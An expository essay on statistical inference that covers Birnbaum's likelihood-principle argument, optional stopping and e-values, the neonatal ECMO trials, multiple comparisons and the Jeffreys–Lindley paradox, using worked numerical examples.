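A Bayesian who chooses a prior without regard to the plan needs no special argument for the likelihood principle. Evans (2014), in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"*, notes that a form of it follows from the ordinary rules of conditional probability. Birnbaum instead derived the principle from conditionality, as in Cox's example of two instruments, and sufficiency, which many frequentists accept. According to sufficiency, if a summary contains everything in the data that depends on θ, two results of an experiment with the same summary should lead to the same conclusion.

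Applied to the coin, the argument runs as follows.

1. Imagine that the researcher chose between the two plans by tossing a second coin, known to be fair. By conditionality, if the second coin picked the 12-toss plan, she should conclude whatever she would have concluded had she intended 12 tosses all along.
2. The same holds if the second coin picked the third-tail plan.
3. In this combined experiment, 9 heads and 3 tails could arise under either plan. When they do, the chance that she was following the 12-toss plan is 220 / (220 + 55), or 80%, whatever the value of θ. Learning which plan she followed therefore gives no information about θ, and by sufficiency she should draw the same conclusion in both cases.
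4. Putting these together, 9 heads and 3 tails should lead to the same conclusion under either plan, even if nobody ever tossed a second coin.

Mayo (2014), in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle*, objects that the steps require incompatible calculations. In the combined experiment, the two results share a p-value only if the researcher averages over both plans, which gives 0.053. But under conditionality, she must report the p-value for the plan she followed, either 0.073 or 0.033. She can't do both with the same result, and if she conditions, the two p-values stay different.

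Peña and Berger reply that Mayo has changed the meaning of sufficiency. She applies it to the output of a method, here the averaged p-value, while Birnbaum applied it to the conclusion a person finally draws. By his definition, a researcher who reports 0.073 under one plan and 0.033 under the other violates sufficiency.

Evans (2013), in *What does the proof of Birnbaum's theorem prove?*, questions how the argument links its steps. Ann and Bob may have taken a course from the same professor, and so may Bob and Carol, without Ann and Carol having a professor in common. Evans shows that, in the same way, conditionality can make two situations each equivalent to a third without making them equivalent to each other. In his example, a researcher can condition on either of two features of the data. If the true value is 1, her estimate is right half the time given one feature and a third of the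 time given the other. Linking the two steps would make these situations equivalent, and Evans doubts that a frequentist would accept that.

Peña and Berger answer that the links hold automatically if every result has a single correct conclusion, since if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z. They also point out that Birnbaum needs conditionality only for experiments chosen by a coin toss, a weaker version than the one Evans criticises. But they agree that his example is awkward for frequentists, who have no general rule for choosing which feature to condition on.

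The mathematics is now settled for problems with finitely many possible outcomes. For these problems, Lincovil Curivil and Patriota (2026), in *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams*, used the proof-checking program Lean to verify versions of Birnbaum's theorem and of all ten numbered results in Evans's paper. They trace the dispute to whether one function should assign a value to the evidence from every experiment and result. If it does, the chain of equalities follows immediately.

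Vos (2026), in *Strong Likelihood Principle*, rejects the principle for a different reason. He defines the likelihood as a function of whole probability distributions, which θ only labels. The two plans involve different families of distributions, so he thinks equating their likelihoods is like equating 50 Canadian dollars with 50 US dollars. The analogy seems weak for the coin, because its chance of heads is a property of the coin and has the same value under both plans.

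Birnbaum himself later rejected the likelihood principle because it gave no control over how often researchers would misinterpret their data. In 1975 he called it "the monster of the likelihood axiom". According to *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024), he seems to have largely lost hope of finding a satisfactory frequentist account of evidence.

The proof appears sound on Birnbaum's definitions. A frequentist can still reject his version of sufficiency, but then has to explain why a researcher's intentions should affect what her data show. The best explanation comes from studies that researchers stop when the results look good.

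### Looking at the data early

Suppose the doctors in the invented trial test the results after every 80 patients, and stop and declare an effect as soon as z is beyond ±1.96. Each test has a 5% Type I error rate, but with up to five tests, they will declare an effect about 14% of the time if the drug does nothing.

| Equally spaced looks | Chance of declaring an effect when there is none |
|---|---|
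| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

The practice is common. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, mentions companies that watch online experiments continuously and researchers who add participants when a result is "almost significant".

If the true value is zero, a researcher who tests after every measurement, with no limit on the sample size, is certain to get a false positive eventually. As data accumulate, z keeps fluctuating, and its largest values grow without limit, though extremely slowly. Mayo imagines a researcher who takes measurements until their average is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens at the 169th. Under the likelihood principle, her result is the same evidence as an identical average from a study that planned 169 measurements. Mayo thinks that treating them alike ignores relevant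 information. If the true value is zero, checking after every measurement gives the researcher about a 40% chance of reaching significance by the 169th, compared with 5% in the planned study.

Frequentists can correct for the looks by raising the threshold. With five equally spaced looks, requiring z to be beyond ±2.41 each time keeps the overall Type I error rate at 5%. Suppose the trial runs to 400 patients and ends with z = −2.2. The result is significant if the doctors looked only at the end, but not if they also looked four times along the way. Many Bayesians find it absurd that the earlier looks change the conclusion when the patients' outcomes are the same.

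A posterior needs no such correction because of how the stopping rule enters the likelihood:

p(data and decision to stop | θ) = p(data | θ) × p(decision to stop | data)

If the doctors decide by looking only at the results so far, the last factor does not involve θ, so it cancels in Bayes' theorem. Kristensen and Parner describe a design in which it would not cancel. A researcher collects the whole sample, finds the point where the average response was highest, and discards everything after it. The choice of cutoff depends on the discarded outcomes, so it carries information about θ.

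The posterior probabilities also remain calibrated in one sense. Suppose a computer draws the drug's true effect from the sceptical prior, simulates a trial, and stops it as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 95%. If we repeat this many times, the drug will reduce deaths in at least 95% of the trials that stop for this reason, however often the computer checks the data.

This guarantee holds only on average over the prior, as it does with a fixed sample size. With a flat prior, a posterior probability of benefit above 97.5% corresponds to z below −1.96. Doctors who check the data five times and stop once the probability passes that level will declare a useless drug beneficial about 7% of the time, instead of 2.5% with a single check. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) simulated studies in which the effect had one fixed size, and found that the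 odds a Bayesian would report differed somewhat from the true odds when the sample size was fixed and much more under optional stopping. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) adds that even the average guarantee requires a prior that does not depend on when the study stops, and several default priors do not meet this condition.

A flat prior provides no average guarantee either, because nobody can draw a true effect at random from it. Its credible intervals match the usual confidence intervals, so a researcher who can keep collecting data indefinitely can always obtain one that excludes zero, even if the drug does nothing. With the sceptic's prior, this only takes longer. The sceptic can reply that under her prior an effect of exactly zero has zero probability, and that effects close enough to zero to cause the same problem are rare. Someone who thinks that a drug may well do nothing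 needs a prior that gives exactly zero a positive probability, and would use a Bayes factor to compare zero with the alternatives.

### Bayes factors and e-values

Bayes factors give some protection against early stopping. If the null hypothesis is true and fixes the probability of every result, as "the coin is fair" does, the chance that the Bayes factor against it ever reaches *k* is at most 1/*k*, however long the researcher continues and however often she checks the data. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) attributes this bound to Ville.

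A betting argument shows why it holds. A gambler starts with $1 and bets at even odds on each toss of a coin. If the coin is fair, her expected wealth is never more than $1, whatever rule she uses to stop. If she stops on reaching $20, and her chance of getting there is q, that outcome alone contributes at least 20q to her expected wealth, so q can't exceed 1/20.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines an e-value as a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. A researcher can update an e-value as data arrive and reject the null hypothesis once it reaches 20. If the updated statistic remains an e-value no matter when she stops, her Type I error rate will be at most 5%, even if she didn't plan when to look at the data.

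For the coin, she could spread her initial dollar evenly over all chances of heads from one half to one. After 9 heads and 3 tails she would have $2.73, whichever plan she was following. This is far short of $20, although the p-value under the third-tail plan was 0.033.

The freedom to stop at any time therefore reduces power. In the invented trial, suppose the doctors bet on one particular effect before seeing the data, and it matched the effect they later observed exactly. If we treat the estimate as normal with a known standard error, their e-value would be *e* raised to z²/2, or 5.3. Even with such a lucky guess, they would need z to be beyond 2.45 to reach an e-value of 20, which is slightly stricter than the threshold of 2.41 for five planned looks. With a less accurate guess, they would need an even larger z.

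A Bayes factor is not always an e-value. In a real trial, the null hypothesis is that the two death rates are equal, but their common value is unknown. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains that in such problems the error guarantee holds with some special priors but can fail with others.

Clinical statisticians already had methods for changing a trial partway through without losing control of errors. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that these methods are formally equivalent to tests based on sequential e-values, though the two differ in emphasis. Designers of adaptive trials try to use the whole 5% allowance for false positives, while users of e-values give up some of it for flexibility. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) places e-values between the two sides of the Birnbaum debate, because e-values are closely related to likelihood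 ratios but can be used without accepting that the likelihood ratio is the proper measure of evidence.

### The neonatal ECMO trials

In the 1980s, two small trials in newborns turned this theoretical dispute into an ethical one. The trials tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of heart-lung support in which a machine takes blood from the body, adds oxygen and returns it. Doctors used ECMO for babies with severe persistent pulmonary hypertension, a condition that deprives the body of oxygen. They believed about 80% of these babies died on conventional treatment, and several centres reported that at least 80% survived on ECMO.

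Robert Bartlett and his colleagues at the University of Michigan were reluctant to keep assigning half the babies to a treatment that seemed much worse. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) describes the rule they used instead. They began with an urn containing one ball for each treatment, and assigned each baby by drawing a ball and putting it back. If the baby survived, they added a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby died, they added one for the other treatment.

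The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died. The next eight all received ECMO and survived, as did two more whom the team treated after reaching its planned total of ten.

Ware and his colleagues in Boston did not think one baby on conventional treatment was enough for a comparison. In 1986 they began a trial that would assign babies to the two treatments in equal numbers until four had died on one of them. All later babies would receive the other treatment, until it too had four deaths or enough survivors to establish that it was better.

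| Trial | Deaths on ECMO | Deaths on conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan (published 1985) | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Boston, randomised phase | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
| Boston, ECMO-only phase | 1 of 20 | none treated |

The p-value for the Michigan trial depends heavily on the assignment rule. If the team had fixed the group sizes at 11 and 1, the chance that the only death would fall in the group of one, with equally good treatments, would be 1/12, or 0.083. Ware reports an exact p-value of 0.051, which L. J. Wei calculated from the urn rule. We can reproduce it by supposing that each baby would have had the same outcome on either treatment, and calculating how often the urn rule would assign all 11 survivors to ECMO. This would happen 3.8% of the time with the second baby, who died, on conventional treatment, and 1.3% of the time with that baby on ECMO too, for a total of 5.1%.

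Ware and a colleague had also calculated a Type I error rate of 50%. The Michigan team planned to choose whichever treatment had the better survival rate, so with equally good treatments they would choose ECMO half the time. Berry (1989), in *Comment*, objected that this rate does not depend on the data. The rate would still be 50% if the urn had assigned equal numbers of babies to each treatment and every baby on one had died while every baby on the other survived.

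In the Boston trial, Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.054 for the 19 randomised babies. Including the next baby, who survived on ECMO, lowers it to 0.043. But Fisher's test assumes fixed group sizes, whereas Ware had planned to count the survivors in each group up to its fourth death. Only one baby ever died on ECMO, so he could say only that the p-value would have been below 0.05. To get a confidence interval he had to use another method, which indicated with 95% confidence that ECMO improved survival by at least 13 percentage points. Berry took this as proof that tying inference to a study's design is impractical, because real trials rarely go exactly as planned.

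Ware used a Bayesian calculation to justify ending randomisation after 19 babies. His prior assigned a probability of one third each to ECMO being worse, equal and better. With the data included, the probability that ECMO was better rose to 89% and the probability that it was worse fell to 1%. He wrote that further randomisation would be hard to defend ethically.

Royall (1989), in *Comment*, used Ware's argument against him. With the same prior, the ten babies randomised in Michigan already gave a 90% probability that ECMO was better and a 1% probability that it was worse. By Ware's standard, randomising even the first baby in Boston was hard to defend. Royall and Berry also condemned the consent procedure, under which doctors did not tell parents of babies on conventional treatment about the trial.

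Kass and Greenhouse (1989), in *Comment*, tried 84 priors that a cautious sceptic might hold. Under the ones they preferred, the Boston randomised phase raised the probability that ECMO was better from 50% to about 95%. Under a prior that gave a 75% probability to ECMO being worse, the probability that it was better still rose to 67%. Bayes factors for the hypothesis of exactly equal survival varied much more, from about 2 to 1 in its favour to about 16 to 1 against it. Kass and Greenhouse called the evidence "by no means overwhelming" but probably enough to stop randomising.

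Royall's reply is a strong argument against Ware's reasoning, but it does not show that the Michigan data were adequate. Although the urn rule drops out of the posterior, differences between the babies still matter. The one baby on conventional treatment was the most severely ill in the trial, and a calculation that treats all ten babies as alike does not account for that.

The Boston results also gave reason to distrust the historical figures. Only 2 of 13 earlier babies at the Boston hospitals had survived on conventional treatment, but 6 of 10 did in the trial. Ware admitted that his team had found those 13 by searching their records for a group with high mortality. When he based his prior on them, the probability that ECMO was better rose to 99.6%, which looks too high given how poorly the earlier cases predicted survival in the trial.

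A larger British trial, the UK Collaborative ECMO Trial, reported in 1996 after conventional randomisation. Of the babies assigned to ECMO, 30 of 93 died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care. ECMO did save lives, as Berry and Royall had believed, though the result can't settle how sure anyone should have been in 1985. (EOLIA, a later trial of ECMO in adults, led to a separate dispute over priors.)

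### Many comparisons

Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false positive, much as testing one outcome repeatedly does. If a drug has no effect and researchers test it separately at each of 20 hospitals at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The simplest frequentist remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

At Hospital A, one of the four hospitals in the invented trial, the drug appeared to prevent 20 deaths per 100 patients, with a standard error of 8.74. Tested alone, this result has a p-value of 0.022. Correcting for four tests raises the p-value to 0.088, which is no longer significant. The estimate is still 20, but stronger evidence is now needed to call the effect significant.

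The hierarchical model instead shrank the estimated benefit to 10.1, with a 95% credible interval from a benefit of 20.6 to a harm of 0.5. Under either method, the data no longer show a clear effect. Adding 96 hospitals would make the Bonferroni threshold much stricter regardless of their results, whereas the shrinkage in the hierarchical model depends on how much the hospitals differ. If the standard deviation between them were 20 points instead of 4, the estimate for Hospital A would shrink only to 18.1.

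Shrinkage is usually more informative when the comparisons are similar enough that the result of one is evidence about another. It is harder to justify for a mixture of unrelated outcomes, such as deaths, headaches and hospital costs, because no common distribution obviously covers them. Bonferroni requires no such distribution, but someone has to decide which tests belong together. It also seems odd that Hospital A's result should become less convincing because a colleague tested something else.

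Bayesian methods do not automatically correct for multiple comparisons. If an analyst gives every hospital its own flat prior, the probability of a benefit at Hospital A is 98.9%, however many other hospitals took part. Kristensen and Parner cite earlier work by Dawid, Senn and others, which found that selecting the most impressive result leaves its posterior unchanged only when the prior treats the unknown effects as independent. A Bayesian who believes the hospitals are similar needs the results from all of them. If the researchers publish only the most impressive hospital's result, she is missing relevant data and should want to know how they chose that hospital.

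E-values do not remove the problem either. Physicists who search many possible masses for a new particle call it the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that e-values allow for repeated looks over time but not for a search across many places. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 places, a physicist would need an e-value of 2,000 at one of them, instead of 20.

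### How much of the disagreement is only apparent?

Kristensen and Parner doubt that early looks at the data affect a posterior as little as many Bayesians claim. They start from a puzzle by the statistician Stephen Senn. Investigators A and B each take five measurements. B plans to stop if the average exceeds 1, while A plans to take five more regardless. The average is 0.77, so B continues, and both finish with the same ten measurements, which average 0.88.

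A frequentist in B's position might adjust the estimate upwards, because studies that continue past such a check tend to underestimate the effect. One correction raises it to 1.2, closer to the true mean of 2 that Kristensen and Parner used to simulate the data. In the usual Bayesian analysis, A and B have the same prior and therefore the same posterior mean, 0.89.

Senn asked why two people with identical beliefs would design different studies. Kristensen and Parner follow this up by giving the stopping threshold a prior of its own, in which high thresholds tend to accompany large effects. B's study continued, which under this prior suggests a high threshold and therefore a large effect. In their example, B's posterior mean rises to 1.62 while A's remains 0.89. The adjustment closely resembles the frequentist correction for bias. They conclude that a posterior ignores the early look only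 if the prior treats the effect and the threshold as independent.

The mathematics is right, but the example depends on an unusual assumption. B's calculation averages over possible thresholds, even though he chose the threshold and knows it was 1. If he uses that knowledge, he learns nothing more from the decision to continue, and his posterior mean is about 1.48. A would get the same answer after learning the threshold and interpreting it the same way. The example also assumes an extremely strong link between the threshold and the true mean, making the threshold as informative about that mean as 400 measurements. It is hard to see how a threshold that a committee takes from a standard table could contain such information.

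So the paper identifies a real condition on the Bayesian claim, but many trials probably meet it. The paper also does not affect the frequentist point that trials that stop early tend to exaggerate benefits. Suppose the invented drug really prevents 8 deaths per 100 patients, and the doctors stop after 200 patients if the benefit exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 12.1 percentage points. About a quarter of such trials will stop, and they will report an average benefit of 15.8 points. A flat prior gives the same exaggerated estimate. The sceptical prior reduces it to 4.7, which is too low for this drug but right on average if large effects are as rare as the sceptic believes.

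## Testing whether an effect is exactly zero

A doctor who thinks the invented drug may well do nothing could give an effect of exactly zero a probability of 50% and spread the other 50% over possible effects in the shape of the sceptic's bell curve. To update this prior he uses the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

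The data have a single probability under the null hypothesis. The alternative covers many possible effects, so he averages the probability of the data over all of them, weighting each effect by the bell curve. The trial's data are 1.6 times as probable under the alternative as under the null, which raises his probability that the drug has any effect from 50% to 61%. His probability that it reduces deaths is 55%, compared with the sceptic's 89%.

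Jeffreys developed tests of this kind in the 1930s. *History and Nature of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2021) quotes his account of their origin. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad studied what Laplace's uniform prior implies about general laws. Under that prior, someone who has checked 1,000 of a million apple trees and found apples on every one should give only a 0.1% probability to the law that all million trees bear apples. Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch concluded that a law can become credible on moderate evidence only if it has some probability of its own from the start. The hypothesis that a treatment has no effect is a law in this sense.

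### Lindley's paradox

Suppose 10,000 people each take a supplement for one month and a placebo for another, in random order, and researchers record the difference in each person's blood pressure. The differences have a known standard deviation of 10 mmHg. On average, blood pressure is 0.196 mmHg lower on the supplement. The standard error is 10/√10,000 = 0.1 mmHg, so z is 1.96 and the p-value is 0.05.

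Let σ be the standard deviation of one observation and n the number of observations. Under the alternative, the true effect has a bell-curve prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the null hypothesis is true, the observed average follows a normal curve with variance σ²/n. Under the alternative the true effect varies as well, so the variance is τ² + σ²/n. Dividing the height of the first curve by the height of the second, at the observed average, gives a formula that Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, states for σ = 1:

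Bayes factor for the null = √(1 + k) × exp(−(z²/2) × k / (1 + k)), where k = nτ²/σ²

If τ is 10 mmHg, the same as σ, then k is 10,000 and the Bayes factor is 100 × 0.147, or about 15.

| Prior standard deviation (τ) | Share of the alternative's prior inside the 95% confidence interval | Bayes factor | Probability of exactly zero, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mmHg | 1.6% | 15 to 1 for the null | 94% |
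| 1 mmHg | 15% | 1.5 to 1 for the null | 60% |
| 0.2 mmHg | 48% | 2 to 1 for the alternative | 32% |

The conclusion depends on how large an effect the researchers would expect if there is one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.39 mmHg. The widest prior puts over 98% of the alternative's probability on effects outside that range. Most of those effects predict the data very poorly, which lowers the average probability that the alternative gives the data. That prior also gives a 32% chance to a change of more than 10 mmHg, which is implausible for a supplement. The narrowest prior allows only for effects of about the size observed, and with it the data count slightly against the null.

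Lindley drew attention to the conflict in 1957 by varying the sample size. If z stays at 1.96 and τ equals σ, the Bayes factor favours the alternative by 1.7 to 1 with 10 observations. With 100 observations it favours the null by 1.5 to 1, and with a million by almost 150 to 1. Robert (2013) calculates in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* that with 16,818 observations, a Bayesian who started at even odds would be 95% sure of the null, while a frequentist would reject it at the 5% level. Lindley concluded that 5% in a small sample "does not mean the same as 5% in to-morrow's large one". Jeffreys had made the same point repeatedly since 1935, and many statisticians now call the conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

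A very wide prior has a similar effect at any sample size. As τ grows, so does k, and the Bayes factor for the null grows without limit whatever the data. In a 1957 note correcting Lindley's algebra, Maurice Bartlett pointed out that a prior spread evenly over the whole number line gives infinite support for the null, which he called a "silly answer". The flat prior that worked well for estimating the invented drug's effect is therefore useless for testing whether the effect is zero. Lovric (2025), in *What the Jeffreys–Lindley Paradox Really Is*, objects to the common practice of calling this second problem Lindley's paradox. The distinction matters in practice because researchers can avoid an absurdly wide prior but will still encounter large samples.

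One person can hold both verdicts. Wagenmakers and Ly construct a data set of 332 observations for which a Bayesian gives odds of 2 to 1 that there is no effect, and 48 to 1 that the effect is positive if there is one. These odds are consistent because whether an effect exists is a different question from which sign it would have. The one-sided p-value is close to the Bayesian's probability that the effect, if there is one, is negative, as the flat-prior identity suggests.

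### The Bayesian defence

Getting 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is better evidence that a coin is fair than getting 5 in 10. If agreement with the null counts for more in a large sample, then a result must lie more standard errors from the null before it counts as evidence against it. Jeffreys thought that any sensible measure of evidence must behave this way.

He also argued that judging the alternative by its best-fitting value gives it an unfair advantage. An effect of exactly 0.196 mmHg makes the supplement data 6.8 times as probable as an effect of zero does, but only zero was proposed before anyone saw the data. Averaging over the prior penalizes the alternative for having so many values to choose from.

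The statistician Jack Good tried to make the point without using a prior. Wagenmakers and Ly simplify one of his examples to a bag of ten balls, some white and some black, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back. The null hypothesis is that five of the ten balls are white. All three results below have a p-value of about 0.006.

| White balls drawn | Share white | Comparison of five white balls with six |
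|---|---|---|
| 120 of 200 | 60% | Six is 56 times better supported |
| 429 of 780 | 55% | About equal |
| 9,690 of 19,000 | 51% | Five is about 10¹³⁵ times better supported |

Rejecting "five white balls" in the last row would be absurd, since six fits far worse and every other number fits worse still. As Wagenmakers and Ly acknowledge, a frequentist can reply that this problem calls for a different test, based on the ratio of the two likelihoods. That reply is fair for the bag but less useful for the supplement, where the possible effects come arbitrarily close to zero.

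Jeffreys also argued that no fixed p-value threshold can minimize the total number of false alarms and missed effects at every sample size. Suppose 1 mmHg is the smallest effect worth finding. With 10,000 people, a 5% test is practically certain to find it, so the researchers can use a stricter threshold. If they declare an effect only when z is beyond 5, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing a 1 mmHg effect are each below one in a million. Egon Pearson accepted that lowering the Type I error rate in such cases was "quite legitimate". A frequentist who did this would not reject the null for the supplement, and the conflict with the Bayesian would disappear.

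*A New Look at Bayesian Testing* (2026) attributes the paradox to evidence thresholds that grow with the logarithm of the sample size, not to a defect in either school. When τ equals σ, the z at which the Bayes factor favors neither hypothesis rises from 2.2 with 100 observations to 3.0 with 10,000 and 3.7 with a million. This slow rise may be why Jeffreys thought his tests and Fisher's would seldom disagree in practice.

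### The frequentist reply

Spanos (2013), in *Who Should Be Afraid of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox?*, accepts that a p-value of 0.05 means different things in small and large samples, but argues that the mistake is to treat every rejection as equally strong evidence for a particular effect, regardless of sample size. His remedy is to calculate how severely the data have tested specific claims about the effect's size. For the supplement, the claim that the effect exceeds 0.1 mmHg has a severity of 0.83, and the claim that it exceeds 0.3 mmHg has a severity of 0.15. The data therefore give little support for an effect large enough to justify recommending the supplement.

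He accuses Bayesians of the opposite mistake, treating a lack of evidence against the null as evidence for it. The charge has some merit. If the supplement really lowers blood pressure by 0.2 mmHg and the researchers use the 10 mmHg prior, 56% of trials of this size would give a Bayes factor of at least 10 in favour of an effect of exactly zero.

Robert, a Bayesian, replies that both methods get the right answer with enough data. If the true effect is 0.2 mmHg, z rises above 1.96 as the trial grows. With a million people it would be about 20, and the Bayes factor would overwhelmingly favour an effect. The paradox compares different studies that happen to have the same z. He also objects that severity requires the user to choose both a severity level and the size of effect that matters. This is true, but a Bayesian who chooses τ also makes a judgement about effect size.

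The choice of τ, the prior standard deviation, is the more serious difficulty. Lovric proves that for every result with p below 0.05, some values of τ give a Bayes factor for the alternative and others give one for the null. With 50 observations and z = 2, a τ of 0.8σ gives 1.2 to 1 for the alternative, and 1.5σ gives 1.5 to 1 for the null. Lovric calls these opposite conclusions, which seems overstated, since odds of 1.2 or 1.5 to 1 are too weak to support any conclusion. If z were 3 with the same 50 observations, τ would have to exceed 12σ for the Bayes factor to favor the null, and hardly anyone would choose that. His example with 5,000 observations and z = 1.96 is more troubling. The Bayes factor is 1.6 to 1 for the alternative if τ is 0.05σ, but 7 to 1 for the null if τ is 0.707σ (the scale of a common software default) and 21 to 1 for the null if τ is 2σ.

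More data will not settle such a disagreement. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, stresses that the prior's influence does not fade here as data accumulate, although it does in estimation. Once the standard error is much smaller than τ, doubling τ doubles the Bayes factor for the null, however large the sample.

One way to avoid the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox is to use a narrower prior in larger studies. Bartlett suggested this because people run large studies when they expect small effects, and *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) shows that the paradox vanishes under priors that express complete indifference to the sample size. Wagenmakers and Ly object that researchers also run large studies because they have the money or can collect data cheaply online. They add that under Bartlett's scheme the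 data can never strongly support the null. For example, if the prior standard deviation τ is always two standard errors, the Bayes factor for the null cannot exceed about 2.2, even if a billion observations average exactly zero.

### Bayesians who reject exact nulls

The paradox arises only if the prior puts extra probability at or near zero, which many Bayesians refuse to do. Cousins collects their objections. Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin wrote in 1995 that realistic priors in social science have no lump of probability at zero. José Bernardo found it hard to accept a method known to go wrong when the true effect is small but not zero. In about fifteen years of looking, Joseph Kadane had found only one null hypothesis he could seriously believe, in a test of an astrologer.

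The paradox doesn't arise for Bayesians like these. With a bell-curve prior that has a standard deviation of 1 mmHg and no lump at zero, the supplement's estimated effect is a reduction of 0.19 mmHg, and the probability that it lowers blood pressure is 97%. They still have to judge whether the effect is large enough to matter, and 0.19 mmHg is too small to matter to anyone.

Physicists are less willing to give up exact nulls. Many of them believe that the photon's mass is exactly zero. Cousins remarks that statisticians who doubt all point hypotheses seem unaware that particle physicists believe some of them. Jeffreys gave an example from genetics. If a breeding experiment produces 459 plants of one type and 137 of another, a geneticist will predict the next batch from Mendel's ratio of 3 to 1 rather than from the observed ratio.

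Whether an exact null is believable depends on the field. It is believable when a theory implies it, or when no known mechanism could produce an effect. It is much less believable for a drug with known biological activity, or for an average of many different effects. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* makes the last point against a popular Bayesian program for meta-analysis. It objects that the program by default gives a 50% prior probability to an average effect of exactly zero, although nobody has shown that half of the average effects in psychology are zero. In its illustration, the estimate of a true average of 0.20 standard deviations first shrinks to 0.10 because the prior favours small effects, and then to 0.05 because half the weight goes to zero.

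Replacing "exactly zero" with "nearly zero" does not always help. Cousins shows that the paradox remains if the null covers a range much narrower than the standard error, and *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) also finds the distortion for small intervals around zero. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) notes that testing an interval under a single prior, with no extra lump of probability on the null, avoids the paradox. Suppose researchers ask whether the supplement changes blood pressure by less than 0.5 mmHg. A frequentist can reject an effect of 0.5 or more with a one-sided p-value of 0.001, and a Bayesian with a flat prior gives a 99.9% probability to an effect smaller than that. Both conclude that the supplement is useless. For most medical decisions, asking whether the effect is that small is better than asking whether it is exactly zero.

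### The most that p = 0.05 can show

Instead of arguing about τ, we can look for the largest Bayes factor against the null that a reasonable prior could produce. For z = 1.96 and a bell curve centred on zero, the maximum is 2.1. Thomas Sellke, M. J. Bayarri and James Berger published a more general bound in 2001, which Fowlie (2022), in *Herding cats?*, states as:

Bayes factor against the null ≤ 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

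The bound follows from how p-values are distributed with and without an effect. If the null is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the density is 1. If there is an effect, small p-values are more likely, and a simple model of this is the density a × p^(a − 1), with a between 0 and 1. The observed p-value is most probable when a = −1/ln p, and substituting this value gives the bound, which holds for p below about 0.37.

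| p-value | Largest Bayes factor against the null | Smallest probability of the null, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | 6.7% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 1.8% |

A Bayes factor can exceed this bound if the researcher predicted the effect precisely. A prediction of exactly 0.196 mmHg, for example, would give a Bayes factor of 6.8. But few theories in medicine or psychology make such precise predictions, and other methods give answers similar to the bound for p = 0.05. The pharmacologist David Colquhoun, for instance, gets about 3.

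George Casella and Roger Berger objected to the last column. They said that most researchers would not give the null even a 10% probability, because people do not run experiments they expect to fail half the time. Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'*, answers that most bright ideas turn out to be wrong. He calculates that a researcher with p = 0.05 would need to have been 87% sure beforehand that the effect was real to bring the risk of a false positive down to 5%, and he doubts that a journal would accept a paper that claimed such certainty. This dispute is about the prior odds, so it does not affect the middle column, which is enough to show that p = 0.05 is weak evidence against an exact null.

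### Significant results in psychology

In *Statistical Evidence in Experimental Psychology*, Wetzels, Matzke and colleagues (2011) checked how much this matters in published research. They calculated a default Bayes factor for each of the 855 usable t-tests (a standard test for comparing averages) in the 2007 issues of two psychology journals. The p-values and Bayes factors almost always favoured the same hypothesis but differed in how strongly they did so. Among results with p between 0.01 and 0.05, 70% had a Bayes factor of less than 3 in favour of an effect, a level that Jeffreys described as "worth no more than a bare mention" and that Wetzels and colleagues call "anecdotal".

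In one experiment, half of the 20 participants moved in a portly manner, without being told why, and then rated a stranger as more "overweight" in character than the other half did. The difference was large, at 0.93 standard deviations, and the original paper reported it as significant, but the Bayes factor was 1.6.

The 70% depends partly on the default prior, which gives half of the alternative's probability to effects of more than one standard deviation. Most effects in psychology are smaller, so a narrower prior would have moved some results above 3, but not all of them, because the general bound is itself below 3 for p-values between about 0.037 and 0.05. Lovric (2025) shows how sensitive the Bayes factor is to such defaults near the threshold. With z = 2 and 50 observations, the narrower default now common in software gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, and modest changes in the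 prior's width move it above or below 1.

The best-known case is Daryl Bem's 2011 report of nine experiments, with over 1,000 participants, that seemed to show people sensing future events. Eight gave significant results, though most of the p-values lay between 0.01 and 0.05. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the experiments with the default Bayesian test in *Why psychologists must change the way they analyze their data*. Some of the Bayes factors slightly favoured precognition, others slightly favoured the null, and nearly all were only anecdotal evidence.

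Bem and two statisticians replied that the default prior was unrealistic and that a more reasonable one gave strong evidence for precognition. In *P-values vs. Bayes Factors*, Lakens (2021) expects most reasonable people would side with Bem about the prior. In a public discussion with Lakens, Wagenmakers agreed that his main prior had not been the best choice, but said that his conclusions held across a range of priors and that Bem's team had combined the Bayes factors wrongly.

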